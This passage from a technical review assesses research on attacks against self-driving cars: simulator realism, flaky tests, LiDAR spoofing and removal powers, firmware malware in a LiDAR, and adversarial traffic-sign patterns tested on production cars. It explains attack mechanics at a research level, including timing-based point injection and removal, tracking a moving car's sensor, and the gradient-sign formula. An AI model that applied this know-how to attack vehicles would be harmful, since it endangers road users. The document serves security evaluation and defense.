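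The absence of an attacker matters most for mixed reality, where the inserted obstacles were the only simulated part of the image and late detection was enough to cause a failure. In a test with an altered stop sign, the tester would insert the sign, so the simulator would supply its colors, sharpness and glare, and the part of the image that matters most for the attack would be the least realistic. Placement can also be inaccurate. When the team compared pairs of virtual obstacles with real ones in the same positions, their outlines in the camera image overlapped by 75% at a distance of 40 centimeters but by only 29% at 160.

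### A correlation of 0.75

PASS, the simulation platform for attacks on driving software, provides contrary evidence. To check its realism, Shen and colleagues printed a stop sign with the ShapeShifter pattern, put it up on a closed-off road and drove past it 20 times at 10 mph, changing its placement between drives. A phone on the windshield recorded each approach, starting about 90 meters from the sign. They then ran the object detector on the video and compared its confidence in each frame with its confidence during one simulated approach.

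They used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.75 over the 20 drives and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Shen and colleagues judged the simulator realistic enough, at least for this type of attack and for their purposes, because researchers commonly call a correlation above 0.5 strong.

This is useful evidence that the detector's response to the sign changes with distance in a similar way in both settings, but it doesn't show that the detector finds the sign in the same frames. Adding a fixed amount to every value in one series doesn't change the correlation, but it can change which frames reach the detection threshold, which was 0.3 for this detector. Suppose the detector's confidence varies between 0.05 and 0.25 on the road and is exactly 0.3 higher in every simulated frame. The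 correlation would be 1, but the detector would find the sign in every simulated frame and never on the road, so only the simulated car would stop.

Even small errors can matter near the detection threshold. A single detection restarts the tracker's count of misses, so one frame just above the threshold can determine whether the car stops, even though it hardly affects a correlation over the entire approach.

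Part of the correlation may also have little to do with the attack. The sign grows larger during every approach, and this alone would make the detector's confidence follow a similar course in both settings. Repeating the comparison with an ordinary stop sign would show how much of the 0.75 comes from this effect. Shen and colleagues report statistical significance for all 20 drives, but this adds little evidence, because an approach at this speed provides some 400 frames over about 20 seconds, and neighboring frames are nearly identical.

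The comparison also didn't cover how the car drove. The physical test was open loop, meaning the detector ran on the recordings afterwards and couldn't affect the driving. In the simulator, ShapeShifter made the car miss its stop at 10 mph, but the correlation isn't evidence that a real car with the same software would have missed it too.

Two other comparisons in the same study are more informative about detection because they count misses. In the original physical tests, the ShapeShifter sign fooled the detector at 11 of 15 combinations of distance and angle. In PASS, it fooled the detector at the same 11 and one more. For Robust Physical Perturbations, the detector missed the sign in 66.4% of frames in PASS and 63.5% in the original outdoor test.

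These results don't contradict the experiment with the model car, because Shen and colleagues compared the output of one component, a widely used detector, while the model car's failures depended on the whole loop. A simulator can show roughly where a pattern confuses a detector and still be wrong about whether the car stops. Checking whether it predicts stopping correctly requires comparing simulated driving with physical driving.

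### What researchers usually measure

Few studies make it possible to connect the two. The October 2026 mapping of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which has two authors in common with the model-car experiment, sorted the measurements in each study by what they describe. The main families were:

- sensor data and perception, such as the share of objects detected: 107 studies
- driving behavior, such as speed and path: 96 studies
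- vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering response: 37 studies
- safety outcomes, such as collisions: 34 studies

A study can belong to several families. Only 61 studies (26%) combined at least two families, nine combined at least three, and three covered all four. Twenty-three studies reported no measurements.

The combinations matter because a simulator flaw changes a test result only through a chain of effects. A camera image may look wrong without changing how the car drives, and a change in driving may not change whether it crashes. But a delay too short to notice in the sensor data can determine whether the car crashes if it is already braking at the last moment. Measuring only images can't distinguish these cases. Even the 61 studies may not have traced the whole chain, since a study can report image quality and collisions without investigating whether one affects the other.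 The mapping did not record how many of them traced it.

The studies also cover some entry points for attacks far more than others. Of the 235, 109 dealt with the realism of roads, traffic and pedestrians, and 105 with perception. Only seven dealt with localization and three with communication networks, so there is little published evidence about the realism of simulated satellite-navigation spoofing or false messages between vehicles. Carmakers may have more evidence, because the mapping included only peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onward and left out industrial reports.

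Lambertenghi and colleagues also call for paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality. A single agreement rate can be misleading. If a car passes all 100 scenarios in simulation but fails five of them in physical tests, the results agree in 95% of scenarios even though the simulator missed every failure.

### When two simulators disagree

Physical tests are expensive, so researchers often compare simulators with each other. The results give reason for caution. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested a pedestrian-detection system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two simulators used in industry. Tests in both revealed weaknesses, but the only consistent finding about when the system became unsafe was that it probably did so above 72 km/h. Some of the differences may have come from the simulators' models of the car and its sensors.

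In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping neural network on the same 70-meter road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG, so a tester using only Udacity would have recorded a pass.

They then measured how often this happens when a program searches for roads on which a system fails. The program starts with random roads, keeps those on which the car comes closest to failing, combines and alters them, and repeats. When it used one simulator, an average of 47% of the failures it found also occurred in other simulators. Their own method, MultiSim, tries every road in two simulators during the search and favors those that cause trouble in both, which raised the figure to 70%. Searching separately in two simulators and combining the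 results afterwards reached 65%.

If a car fails on a road in one simulator but not in another, at least one simulator is wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both simulators may leave out the same effect, such as lens flare in the camera images, and produce the same wrong result. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assumed that a failure in all three simulators was a genuine defect, but did not check this with a physical car.

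Simulators also disagree when one is deliberately simpler. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware Mini, a compact version of the Autoware driving stack, in CARLA and in a basic simulator. In an emergency-braking test, the basic simulator was 1.8 times as fast as CARLA. The team trained a program to predict from a scenario's details whether the two would agree. They ran the scenario in CARLA if disagreement seemed likely and in the basic simulator otherwise. Across this test and two others, one with a different driving system and pair of simulators, the method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the detailed simulator.

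This is a sensible way to save time, but "confirmed" means only that the detailed simulator reproduced the failure. The basic simulator also gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles, and the model car passed every run when it had the same information. Blinding a camera or altering a sign would have no effect in the basic simulator, so attacks on perception need to be tested in the detailed one.

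### When the same run ends differently

A simulated test can pass on one run and fail on another although nobody has changed anything. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Fixing the simulation's starting values should prevent this, but several sources of variation may remain. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics and graphics calculations, small changes in how long neural networks take to run, and delays in ROS messages. In a closed loop, a small difference can grow, because a car that brakes one frame later receives different images from then on.

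Estimates of how often simulation tests are flaky, meaning that they give different results when repeated unchanged, vary widely. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and events. A later CARLA release made its physics deterministic in synchronous mode, but the problem persisted. According to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that about a third of its CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky. The summary mentions bugs and the graphics engine as causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate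 of only 1% to 5%, depending on how strictly failure is defined. The studies used different tests and definitions, so neither figure is a general rate.

The driving stack can make results vary between identical runs even if the simulator is consistent. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Baidu's Apollo in SVL, the simulator that PASS used. Many of the failures could not be fully reproduced with identical settings, and one of the main reasons was that Apollo is not deterministic. SVL also became slower as the number of tests grew.

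For the PASS correlation, Shen and colleagues used only one simulated approach because, in their experience, simulated results were generally stable. Their stop-sign tests support this, since in each configuration the car missed its stop either in all ten runs or in none. But those tests used a simpler driving stack than Apollo, so a tester who attacks Apollo in the same simulator can't assume the same stability and should repeat every run.

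Flaky tests are a particular problem for attack research because they can make a useless attack look successful. Suppose the driverless taxi misses a stop in 10% of simulated runs without any attack. A tester who makes one run without a pattern on the sign and one with it has a 9% chance of seeing a stop followed by a missed stop, even if the pattern does nothing. If the tester tries 50 useless patterns once each, the chance that at least one of them appears to work is

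$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky outcomes are common and can significantly change the results of randomized searches for failures. The remedy is to choose a pattern in one set of runs and measure its success in a new set, alongside an equal number of runs with an ordinary sign. In the example, the useless pattern's failure rate would fall back to about 10%.

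### Attacks that exploit the simulator's errors

Repeating the runs doesn't help if the simulator makes the same mistake every time. This is a greater danger for attacks than for ordinary safety tests, because many attacks are the product of a search. A program tries a pattern, scores its effect, changes the pattern and tries again, often thousands of times. The score of a pattern $a$ in the simulator is the sum of its real effect and the simulator's error for that pattern:

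$$S(a) = T(a) + E(a)$$

The search maximizes $S$ but cannot separate the contribution of $T$ from that of $E$. It therefore tends to select patterns for which the simulator errs in the attacker's favor, even if the simulator is correct on average.

The effect can be large. Suppose a program tries 1,000 patterns, each of which would hide a real sign in 20% of frames, and the simulator's error varies randomly between patterns with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking pattern will then score about 52% in the simulator, although it is no better than the others on the road. With only ten patterns, the best score would be about 35%, so a longer search exaggerates more. In practice, some patterns really are better than others. If real effects and errors vary equally, about half of the top pattern's apparent advantage is real.

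A search for attack patterns can exploit specific errors in the simulator. A simulated camera may show fine details that a real lens would blur, or colors that no printer can produce. A simulated surface may look the same from every angle because the graphics engine leaves out glare. A pattern that depends on any of these errors will work consistently in simulation but may fail on a real sign.

When a program searched for difficult roads in one simulator, more than half of the failures it found did not occur in others. A search that had to satisfy two simulators at once did considerably better. The first program may therefore have been finding peculiarities of its simulator, but this isn't proof, because Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco did not report how often failures on randomly chosen roads carry over. A program can also change only a few properties of a road, such as the sharpness of its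 bends, whereas a printed pattern has thousands of pixels and so gives a search many more opportunities to exploit an error.

Attack designers try to counter this. The version of Robust Physical Perturbations that Shen and colleagues rebuilt averages its score over many random changes in how the sign appears. It also penalizes colors that printers can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. These measures make a pattern less dependent on details that would disappear on a real sign, but they cover only the errors the designer has thought of.

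Shen and colleagues argue that a simulator can count as one more environment in which a practical attack should work. This is reasonable for an attack developed elsewhere, such as ShapeShifter, the attack behind the correlation of 0.75. Its inventors did not design it for SVL and had already tested it on real signs. Its success in both settings is therefore weak evidence that a pattern optimized inside the simulator would also work on real signs, because that pattern's success may depend on the simulator's errors.

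A search can also miss real attacks, because it can't find an attack that depends on an effect the simulator leaves out. In the mirror experiment, the simulated mirror could only add points, so a program searching for the most dangerous mirror position would never have discovered that a real mirror can hide an obstacle. A tester could have mistaken the lack of findings for evidence that the system resists the attack.

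## Does the testbed give the attacker realistic powers?

Even a simulator with perfect physics and graphics would give misleading results if testers gave the attacker the wrong powers. Laser attacks on LiDARs are the best example, because researchers have since measured powers that earlier studies only assumed.

### How a laser adds or hides an object

A LiDAR converts the round-trip time $t$ of each laser pulse into a distance $d$, using the speed of light $c$:

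$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A LiDAR echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means a surface is 15 meters away. A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from a similar pulse sent by someone else, so an attacker can make it record a false time, which is called spoofing. Each nanosecond of error moves a point 15 centimeters along the sensor's line of sight, so the attacker can change the point's apparent distance but not its direction.

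To inject an object, the attacker has to put many points at chosen distances, which requires predicting when the sensor will fire. To remove an object, the attacker has to displace the points on its surface. One method makes the points appear so close to the sensor that it discards them, which also requires exact timing. Another method, high-frequency removal, works without predicting the sensor's timing. It sends pulses faster than the sensor does, which scatters the points to random distances so that the object loses its shape.

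### The 200-point attacker

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024) traces how the standard attack model came about. In 2017, researchers placed about ten false points in a scan from the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 laser channels. Other teams raised the number to 60 in 2019 and about 200 in 2020. After that, researchers usually simulated an attacker who could place 200 points in any pattern.

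The 200-point limit came from a single sensor model, and nobody had shown that a spoofer could control the pattern of points. Both the limit and the assumption of control influenced later research. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so attack designers limited to 200 looked for small patterns that exploited weaknesses in the detector. Some defenses relied on the same limit and assumed that a spoofer could never imitate a car convincingly.

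### Nine sensors instead of one

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDARs, three older and six newer, and published injection counts for seven. With better optics and electronics, they placed more than 6,000 points on the VLP-16 from up to ten meters away, over 30 times the 200 points allowed in the standard attacker model. They could also draw recognizable shapes, including a car. Single points were typically off by about 10 centimeters, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimeters from scan to scan. An attacker could therefore do far more to this sensor than the standard model allowed, and a defense that passed tests against 200 points might fail against 6,000.

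For the other sensors, the standard model gave the attacker too much control. Many newer LiDARs randomly vary the time between pulses, and the Hesai XT32 sends pulses in pairs whose spacing serves as a fingerprint. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also prevent a spoofer from predicting the next pulse.

| LiDAR | Obstacle to a chosen pattern | Points injected | Points removed by high-frequency pulses |
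|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |

An attacker could place false points in a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, false points always came in pairs at the same distance. On the Horizon, an attacker can add thousands of points but can't control where they appear, because the random timing alone displaces them by up to 45 meters. The Ouster sensor's low count is weak evidence about its defenses, because the sensor uses a different wavelength from the team's laser, and an attacker with a matching laser might do much better.

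The team then tested whether detectors would report a false car. They applied the measured errors to 15 versions of a street scene, with the false car up to 14 meters ahead. Five detectors trained on the KITTI recordings reported it in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but the averages fell to between 16% and 34% with the random timing of the newer sensors.

The training data mattered even more than the type of detector. Against the PointPillars detector, the average success rate under random timing ranged from 10% for the version in Baidu's Apollo to 100% for a version trained on nuScenes, another driving dataset. The nuScenes version can detect a car from as few as ten points, which helps it find mostly hidden cars but also makes it easy to deceive. The scoring also favored the attacker, because any overlap between a detected object and the intended car counted as a success. A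 control test with random points would have shown how much of the 100% came from the detector reporting cars too readily.

Guessing the spoofer's errors instead of measuring them can also distort a test. An earlier model moved the false points an average of one meter forward and one meter up, although a spoofer can only move a point along the line of sight. Attacks generally succeeded less often with the guessed errors than with the measured ones, which made detectors look more robust than they were.

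### A simulated crash with perfect aim

High-frequency removal worked on several of the newer sensors. In a physical test, it hid five cars from Apollo's detector for ten seconds. To see whether this could cause a crash, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues ran Apollo in the SVL simulator and had it approach a stationary car at 40 km/h.

When the attack began at least 18 meters from the stationary car, the simulated vehicle hit the car in all ten runs with each of the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios. When it began at ten meters, only one of 30 runs ended in a collision. The attacker therefore has to start early and keep the attack going, since the vehicle takes about 1.6 seconds to cover 18 meters at 40 km/h. With the XT32, the attack could still hide a car from a detector in up to 32% of cases but caused no collisions at any starting distance, which is another example of component-level success with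 no system-level effect.

The simulation took the share of points removed at each angle from measurements on stationary sensors no more than ten meters from the laser. But the simulated attacker never lost aim at a sensor moving at 40 km/h, a power nobody had yet demonstrated.

### From 5 to 60 km/h

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested on a private road whether an attacker could aim at a moving vehicle's LiDAR. According to their survey of physical experiments, earlier attacks had been shown only on targets moving at 5 km/h or less, and none had worked from more than 15 meters away. Aiming gets harder with distance because a one-degree error at 100 meters misses by 1.7 meters. Their device tracks the infrared light the LiDAR emits, and could aim at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 meters away. According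 to the team's conference slides, it cost $2,300 plus about $10,000 for laboratory equipment, so money would not stop a determined attacker, though building it takes considerable expertise.

In the removal trials, a pedestrian stood ten meters from the device and two meters to the side of the lane. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The team attacked the Horizon with high-frequency removal. They attacked the Hesai AT128, which uses pulse fingerprints, with a stronger version that concentrates its pulses at the times the sensor scans the target.

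The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are calculated from the detection rates the paper lists for comparison.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
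| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |

The Horizon result is strong because the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 meters away. At 60 km/h, a car needs about that distance to brake, plus about eight meters more if it takes half a second to react. At ten scans a second, four runs would give about 24 scans between 30 and 20 meters, so 96% means the detector found the pedestrian in roughly one scan.

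The paper reports a 50% attack success rate for the AT128 between 20 and 30 meters, but the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack, so the trials show no effect in that range. The effect is clear from 40 meters outward. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at closer range mainly to scans in which their device failed to pick up the sensor's light and so did not fire.

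The stronger attack also worked on the XT32, the sensor that had prevented every simulated collision in the earlier study. In an outdoor test with a stationary sensor, it made Apollo's detector miss a car 12 meters away, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. The earlier simulation had therefore shown only that the XT32 resisted the attack equipment of the time. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still describes high-frequency removal as one of the most effective spoofing attacks, and existing countermeasures as insufficient to keep a car from missing pedestrians.

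### Who was driving?

A person drove the car in every 60 km/h trial. For the trials controlled by driving software, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a small development vehicle running Autoware.AI, which the Kia in the mirror study also ran.

| Trial | LiDAR | Driver | Top speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Horizon | Person | 60 km/h | Detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans beyond 20 m |
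| Hide a pedestrian | AT128 | Person | 60 km/h | Clear effect from 40 m outward |
| Inject a wall | VLP-32c | Person | 60 km/h | About 1,000 false points at 20–30 m |
| Hide an inflatable car | VLP-32c | Autoware.AI | 5 km/h | Vehicle hit the inflatable car |
| Inject a wall | VLP-32c | Autoware.AI | 15 km/h | Vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted |

Without an attack, the development vehicle stopped seven meters before the inflatable car. The team kept to 5 km/h to avoid damage, and the test road allowed at most 15 km/h. No trial combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and driving software in control of the vehicle. The crash and the 60 km/h speed come from separate experiments, so this work does not demonstrate a crash at 60 km/h.

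Sato, Suzuki and colleagues consider it very likely that the effects would combine. That is a reasonable inference for removal, because software that relies on LiDAR would not brake for an obstacle it can't detect. But the software that crashed used a simple method of grouping LiDAR points, and a newer stack might still detect the pedestrian with its cameras or radar. The inference is weaker for injection. The laboratory attack on the VLP-32c placed 9,711 points, while the attack on the moving car averaged about 1,000 at 20 to 30 meters and 248 at 50 to 60 meters. A simulation that used the laboratory figure at road speed would give the attacker about ten times too many points, or more.

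### Powers measured on another sensor

Recent simulated studies draw on these measurements instead of guessing, but a measurement from one sensor may not apply to another. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added simulated spoofing to recordings from Waymo's cars and tested nine detectors on more than 460,000 LiDAR scans. They injected copies of real vehicles with 100 to 1,000 points, or removed points around a target vehicle, for up to 32 scans, or about three seconds, per attack.

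Their removal rates match those Sato, Suzuki and colleagues measured indoors on the AT128, with the laser two meters away. When the attack covered a 60-degree sector, it removed 90% of the points on the AT128 but only 38% on the XT32. Neither figure comes from the LiDAR that made Waymo's recordings. The injected vehicles also keep a chosen shape, but only the VLP-16 allowed this among the seven sensors with published counts.

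The main finding is that detectors with better scores on ordinary data resisted removal better but were easier to deceive with injected vehicles. In the hardest injection test, success rates ranged from 32% to 54%. Errors in the attack model may affect the ranking of detectors less than they affect these percentages, since every detector faced the same attacker. The ranking could still change, because random timing in the nine-sensor study protected some detectors very well and others hardly at all. Zhang, Panse and colleagues say the ranking still needs to be confirmed with real spoofing hardware.

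### Questions to ask about an attack model

For each power in an attack model, a reader can ask whether anyone has measured it, on which device, at what speed and range, and how long the attacker could sustain it. The original 200-point model used a measured number of points but assumed their pattern, and the simulated Apollo crashes relied on measured removal but assumed the attacker's aim. Some attacks avoid these limits. The mirror that Yahia and colleagues placed beside the road needs neither a laser nor timing.

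In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly rate attacks by how precisely the attacker controls the error, how continuous the error is, whether the victim is moving and how near the victim the effect appears. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't receive their top rating for continuity. They consider it difficult to fake an object within five meters of a modern LiDAR, but a false vehicle farther away may be enough if it moves and the driving software predicts a collision with it. Whether an attacker's power is sufficient therefore depends on the driving software as well as the sensor.

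Attackers can also target systems other than object detection. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used changing patterns of false LiDAR points to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, even in places with many landmarks. They could detect the attack by comparing that estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors. A testbed that measures only object detection would not show the attack's effect on the position estimate or whether the defense works.

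The satellite-navigation models described earlier leave these questions untested because the tester simply changes the position. To establish that a real attack is possible, someone would have to show that a particular receiver accepts the false signals, how far and how quickly the signals can shift its position, and whether the attacker can maintain them while the car drives away. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also say the attack works only if the vehicle gives satellite data more weight than its other sources of position, such as LiDAR matched to a map.

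How fast an attacker shifts the car's reported position can determine whether the attack works. If a simulator moves that position ten meters sideways in a tenth of a second, the implied sideways speed is 360 km/h, which software could reject by comparing it with the wheel sensors. A shift of half a meter per second is much harder to notice, and after four seconds it could put the car two meters off course. A car that ignores the sudden jump might still follow the slow drift, so testing only the jump could give false confidence.

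When an attacker controls one program in the driving stack, called a compromised software node, the attacker's powers depend on which messages the program can read and send, how often it can send them, and whether it survives a restart. Range and aim are irrelevant. A tester who lets a hijacked camera program write directly to the planner should first check that the vehicle's permissions allow this. The tester also needs to specify whether the genuine program keeps running, because if it does, the planner might receive two conflicting streams and reject both.

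### An attacker inside the sensor

All the spoofing models above assume the attacker is outside the LiDAR. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) instead put dormant malware into the firmware of an Ouster OS1-128. A coded light signal from a handheld device activates it in about 0.4 seconds. The malware can then add false points, delete real ones or stop the sensor's output.

This attacker doesn't have to aim precisely or maintain the signal. Random timing and pulse fingerprints don't protect against the attack, because the malware changes the data after the sensor has processed the echoes. An attack model that lets a tester edit any point in any scan is therefore close to realistic for this attacker, although it would give an attacker using a roadside laser far more power than they really have.

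Hallyburton and Pajic activated the malware from up to 300 feet (about 90 meters) away, and also activated it on a car passing at about 35 mph (56 km/h). Indoors, reflections off walls and ceilings were enough to activate it, but a signal through the window of a commercial building failed. They report that every trial eventually succeeded, but they don't give a success rate per attempt. Outdoors, ambient light occasionally set off the malware, so an attacker could not fully control when it activated.

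In the drive-by trials, the sensor was on the car's roof and had no connection to its controls. For the driving tests, Hallyburton and Pajic used a tactical autonomous vehicle with unmodified production software and sent the signal from about 100 feet away. When the sensor stopped sending data, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When the malware added false people to the data, the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its route. When the malware deleted a traffic barrel from the data, the vehicle drove into the barrel, although its cameras were working normally. Each outcome was demonstrated only once, so the tests show that it can happen on this vehicle but not how often it would.

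The experiment did not test whether an attacker could get malware into the sensor, which is the most important power in this threat model. Ouster's engineers helped modify the firmware in a closed test environment, and the study found no weakness in the company's normal production or updates. Hallyburton and Pajic argue, plausibly, that a dishonest supplier, a compromised update or a maintenance connection could let the malware in, and that a digital signature would not help if someone inserted the code before the manufacturer signed it.

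## Do attacks that work on research systems work on production cars?

Few researchers get to attack a vehicle that runs unmodified production software, as Hallyburton and Pajic did. Most test their attacks on open-source software, such as the driving stacks Apollo and Autoware or the driver-assistance program OpenPilot. In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 papers on attacks against perception and found that most tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only some on physical equipment. They attribute this to cost, safety rules and the availability of equipment.

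Open software is also easier to study. Researchers can see what the detector found in each frame and test protections one by one. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) is an example. With a production car, researchers can usually see only what appears on the dashboard or travels over the car's internal network.

News about attacks on research systems can make them sound like attacks on production cars. In September 2026, the University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that black-and-white stripes could make an autonomous vehicle misjudge the distance to an obstacle. The underlying study, *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026), tested two commercial stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the images from two lenses.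 With one of them, the stripes made obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. A half-second attack also triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework, and the team repeated the attack in CARLA at up to 40 km/h. These results are good evidence about the cameras and the framework, but a production car with other cameras or software might not brake.

### Designing an attack on a substitute

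To design a deceptive pattern efficiently, an attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the model's error. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, explain the simplest method. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon_0\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, $\theta$ stands for the model's internal parameters, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a small number. The formula makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the error. The calculation requires $\theta$, so the attack is white-box, meaning the attacker must know the model's internals.

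Carmakers don't publish these parameters, but an attacker can design the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also fools the car. This is a common form of black-box attack. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes white-box attacks as more direct and efficient, and black-box attacks as closer to real conditions.

A pattern that fools a research system will fool a production car only if the two systems make similar mistakes. The carmaker may have trained its model on different images, and its camera may process colors and brightness differently. Even if the pattern fools the car's detector, a tracker or another sensor may correct the error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found in their survey of sensor attacks that black-box versions are usually weaker than white-box ones. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only four against a system that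 combines several sensors. Some attacks also require information that an attacker is unlikely to have, such as the victim's own LiDAR scans, which one attack uses to calculate false satellite-navigation signals.

### An early test on a real car

In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car. They used their own models to design about 1,500 signs, displayed them on a television screen and photographed them from several angles. They then ran a different model on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it recognized the unaltered sign, and the team printed some of these at full size.

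The team drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert and read its responses from its CAN bus. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap. A pattern can therefore transfer to a closed product, but 40% is not the success rate of a typical pattern, because the team had filtered out most of the candidates before printing any. They had at first expected fewer than 5% to transfer.

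The percentage also depends on what counts as success. The team counted an attack as successful if the car displayed the speed the attacker had chosen, or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, which unexpectedly happened with some signs. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defense. In a test of attacks meant to hide signs, an ignored sign would count as a successful attack.

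### Four cars and three attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test of such attacks on production cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested, and call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed-limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, which makes five functions to attack.

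They chose attacks that hide a sign and that had already, in physical tests, fooled models other than the one they were designed on. Three qualified: Robust Physical Perturbations and Seeing Isn't Believing, both of which Shen and colleagues had tried in PASS, and Fooling the Eyes, a 2022 attack whose inventors had reported success against one unnamed production car.

None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. They then tested each attack on the research model and at the distances used in its original paper. Robust Physical Perturbations succeeded in 60.5% of cases, compared with 63.5% originally, and Fooling the Eyes in 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. Seeing Isn't Believing succeeded in 84.5%, up from 60.5%. If the attacks failed on production cars, poor reproduction would therefore be an unlikely explanation.

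The team designed new patterns for the cars using two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which work in different ways. It tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitutes and five functions three times each, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All five functions displayed the ordinary signs every time.

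### Two successes in 30 combinations

The table shows the number of runs in which the attack hid the sign. The second column gives the success rate each original paper reported against models other than the one the attack was designed on.

| Attack | Original paper | Substitute | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2 to C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 18.9% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
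| Robust Physical Perturbations | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | 46.1% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Fooling the Eyes | 89.8% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Fooling the Eyes | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the three original papers. Anyone relying on those papers would have greatly overestimated the danger to these cars.

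Research results can understate the danger to a particular product as well as overstate it, and both happened with C2's stop-sign function. Robust Physical Perturbations had the lowest reported success rate, under 20%, but the version designed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Fooling the Eyes had the highest reported success rate but never worked on C2. Wang, Xie and colleagues could not determine why C2 was so vulnerable. They suggest that its manufacturer may have been slow to adopt newer models, or may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms.

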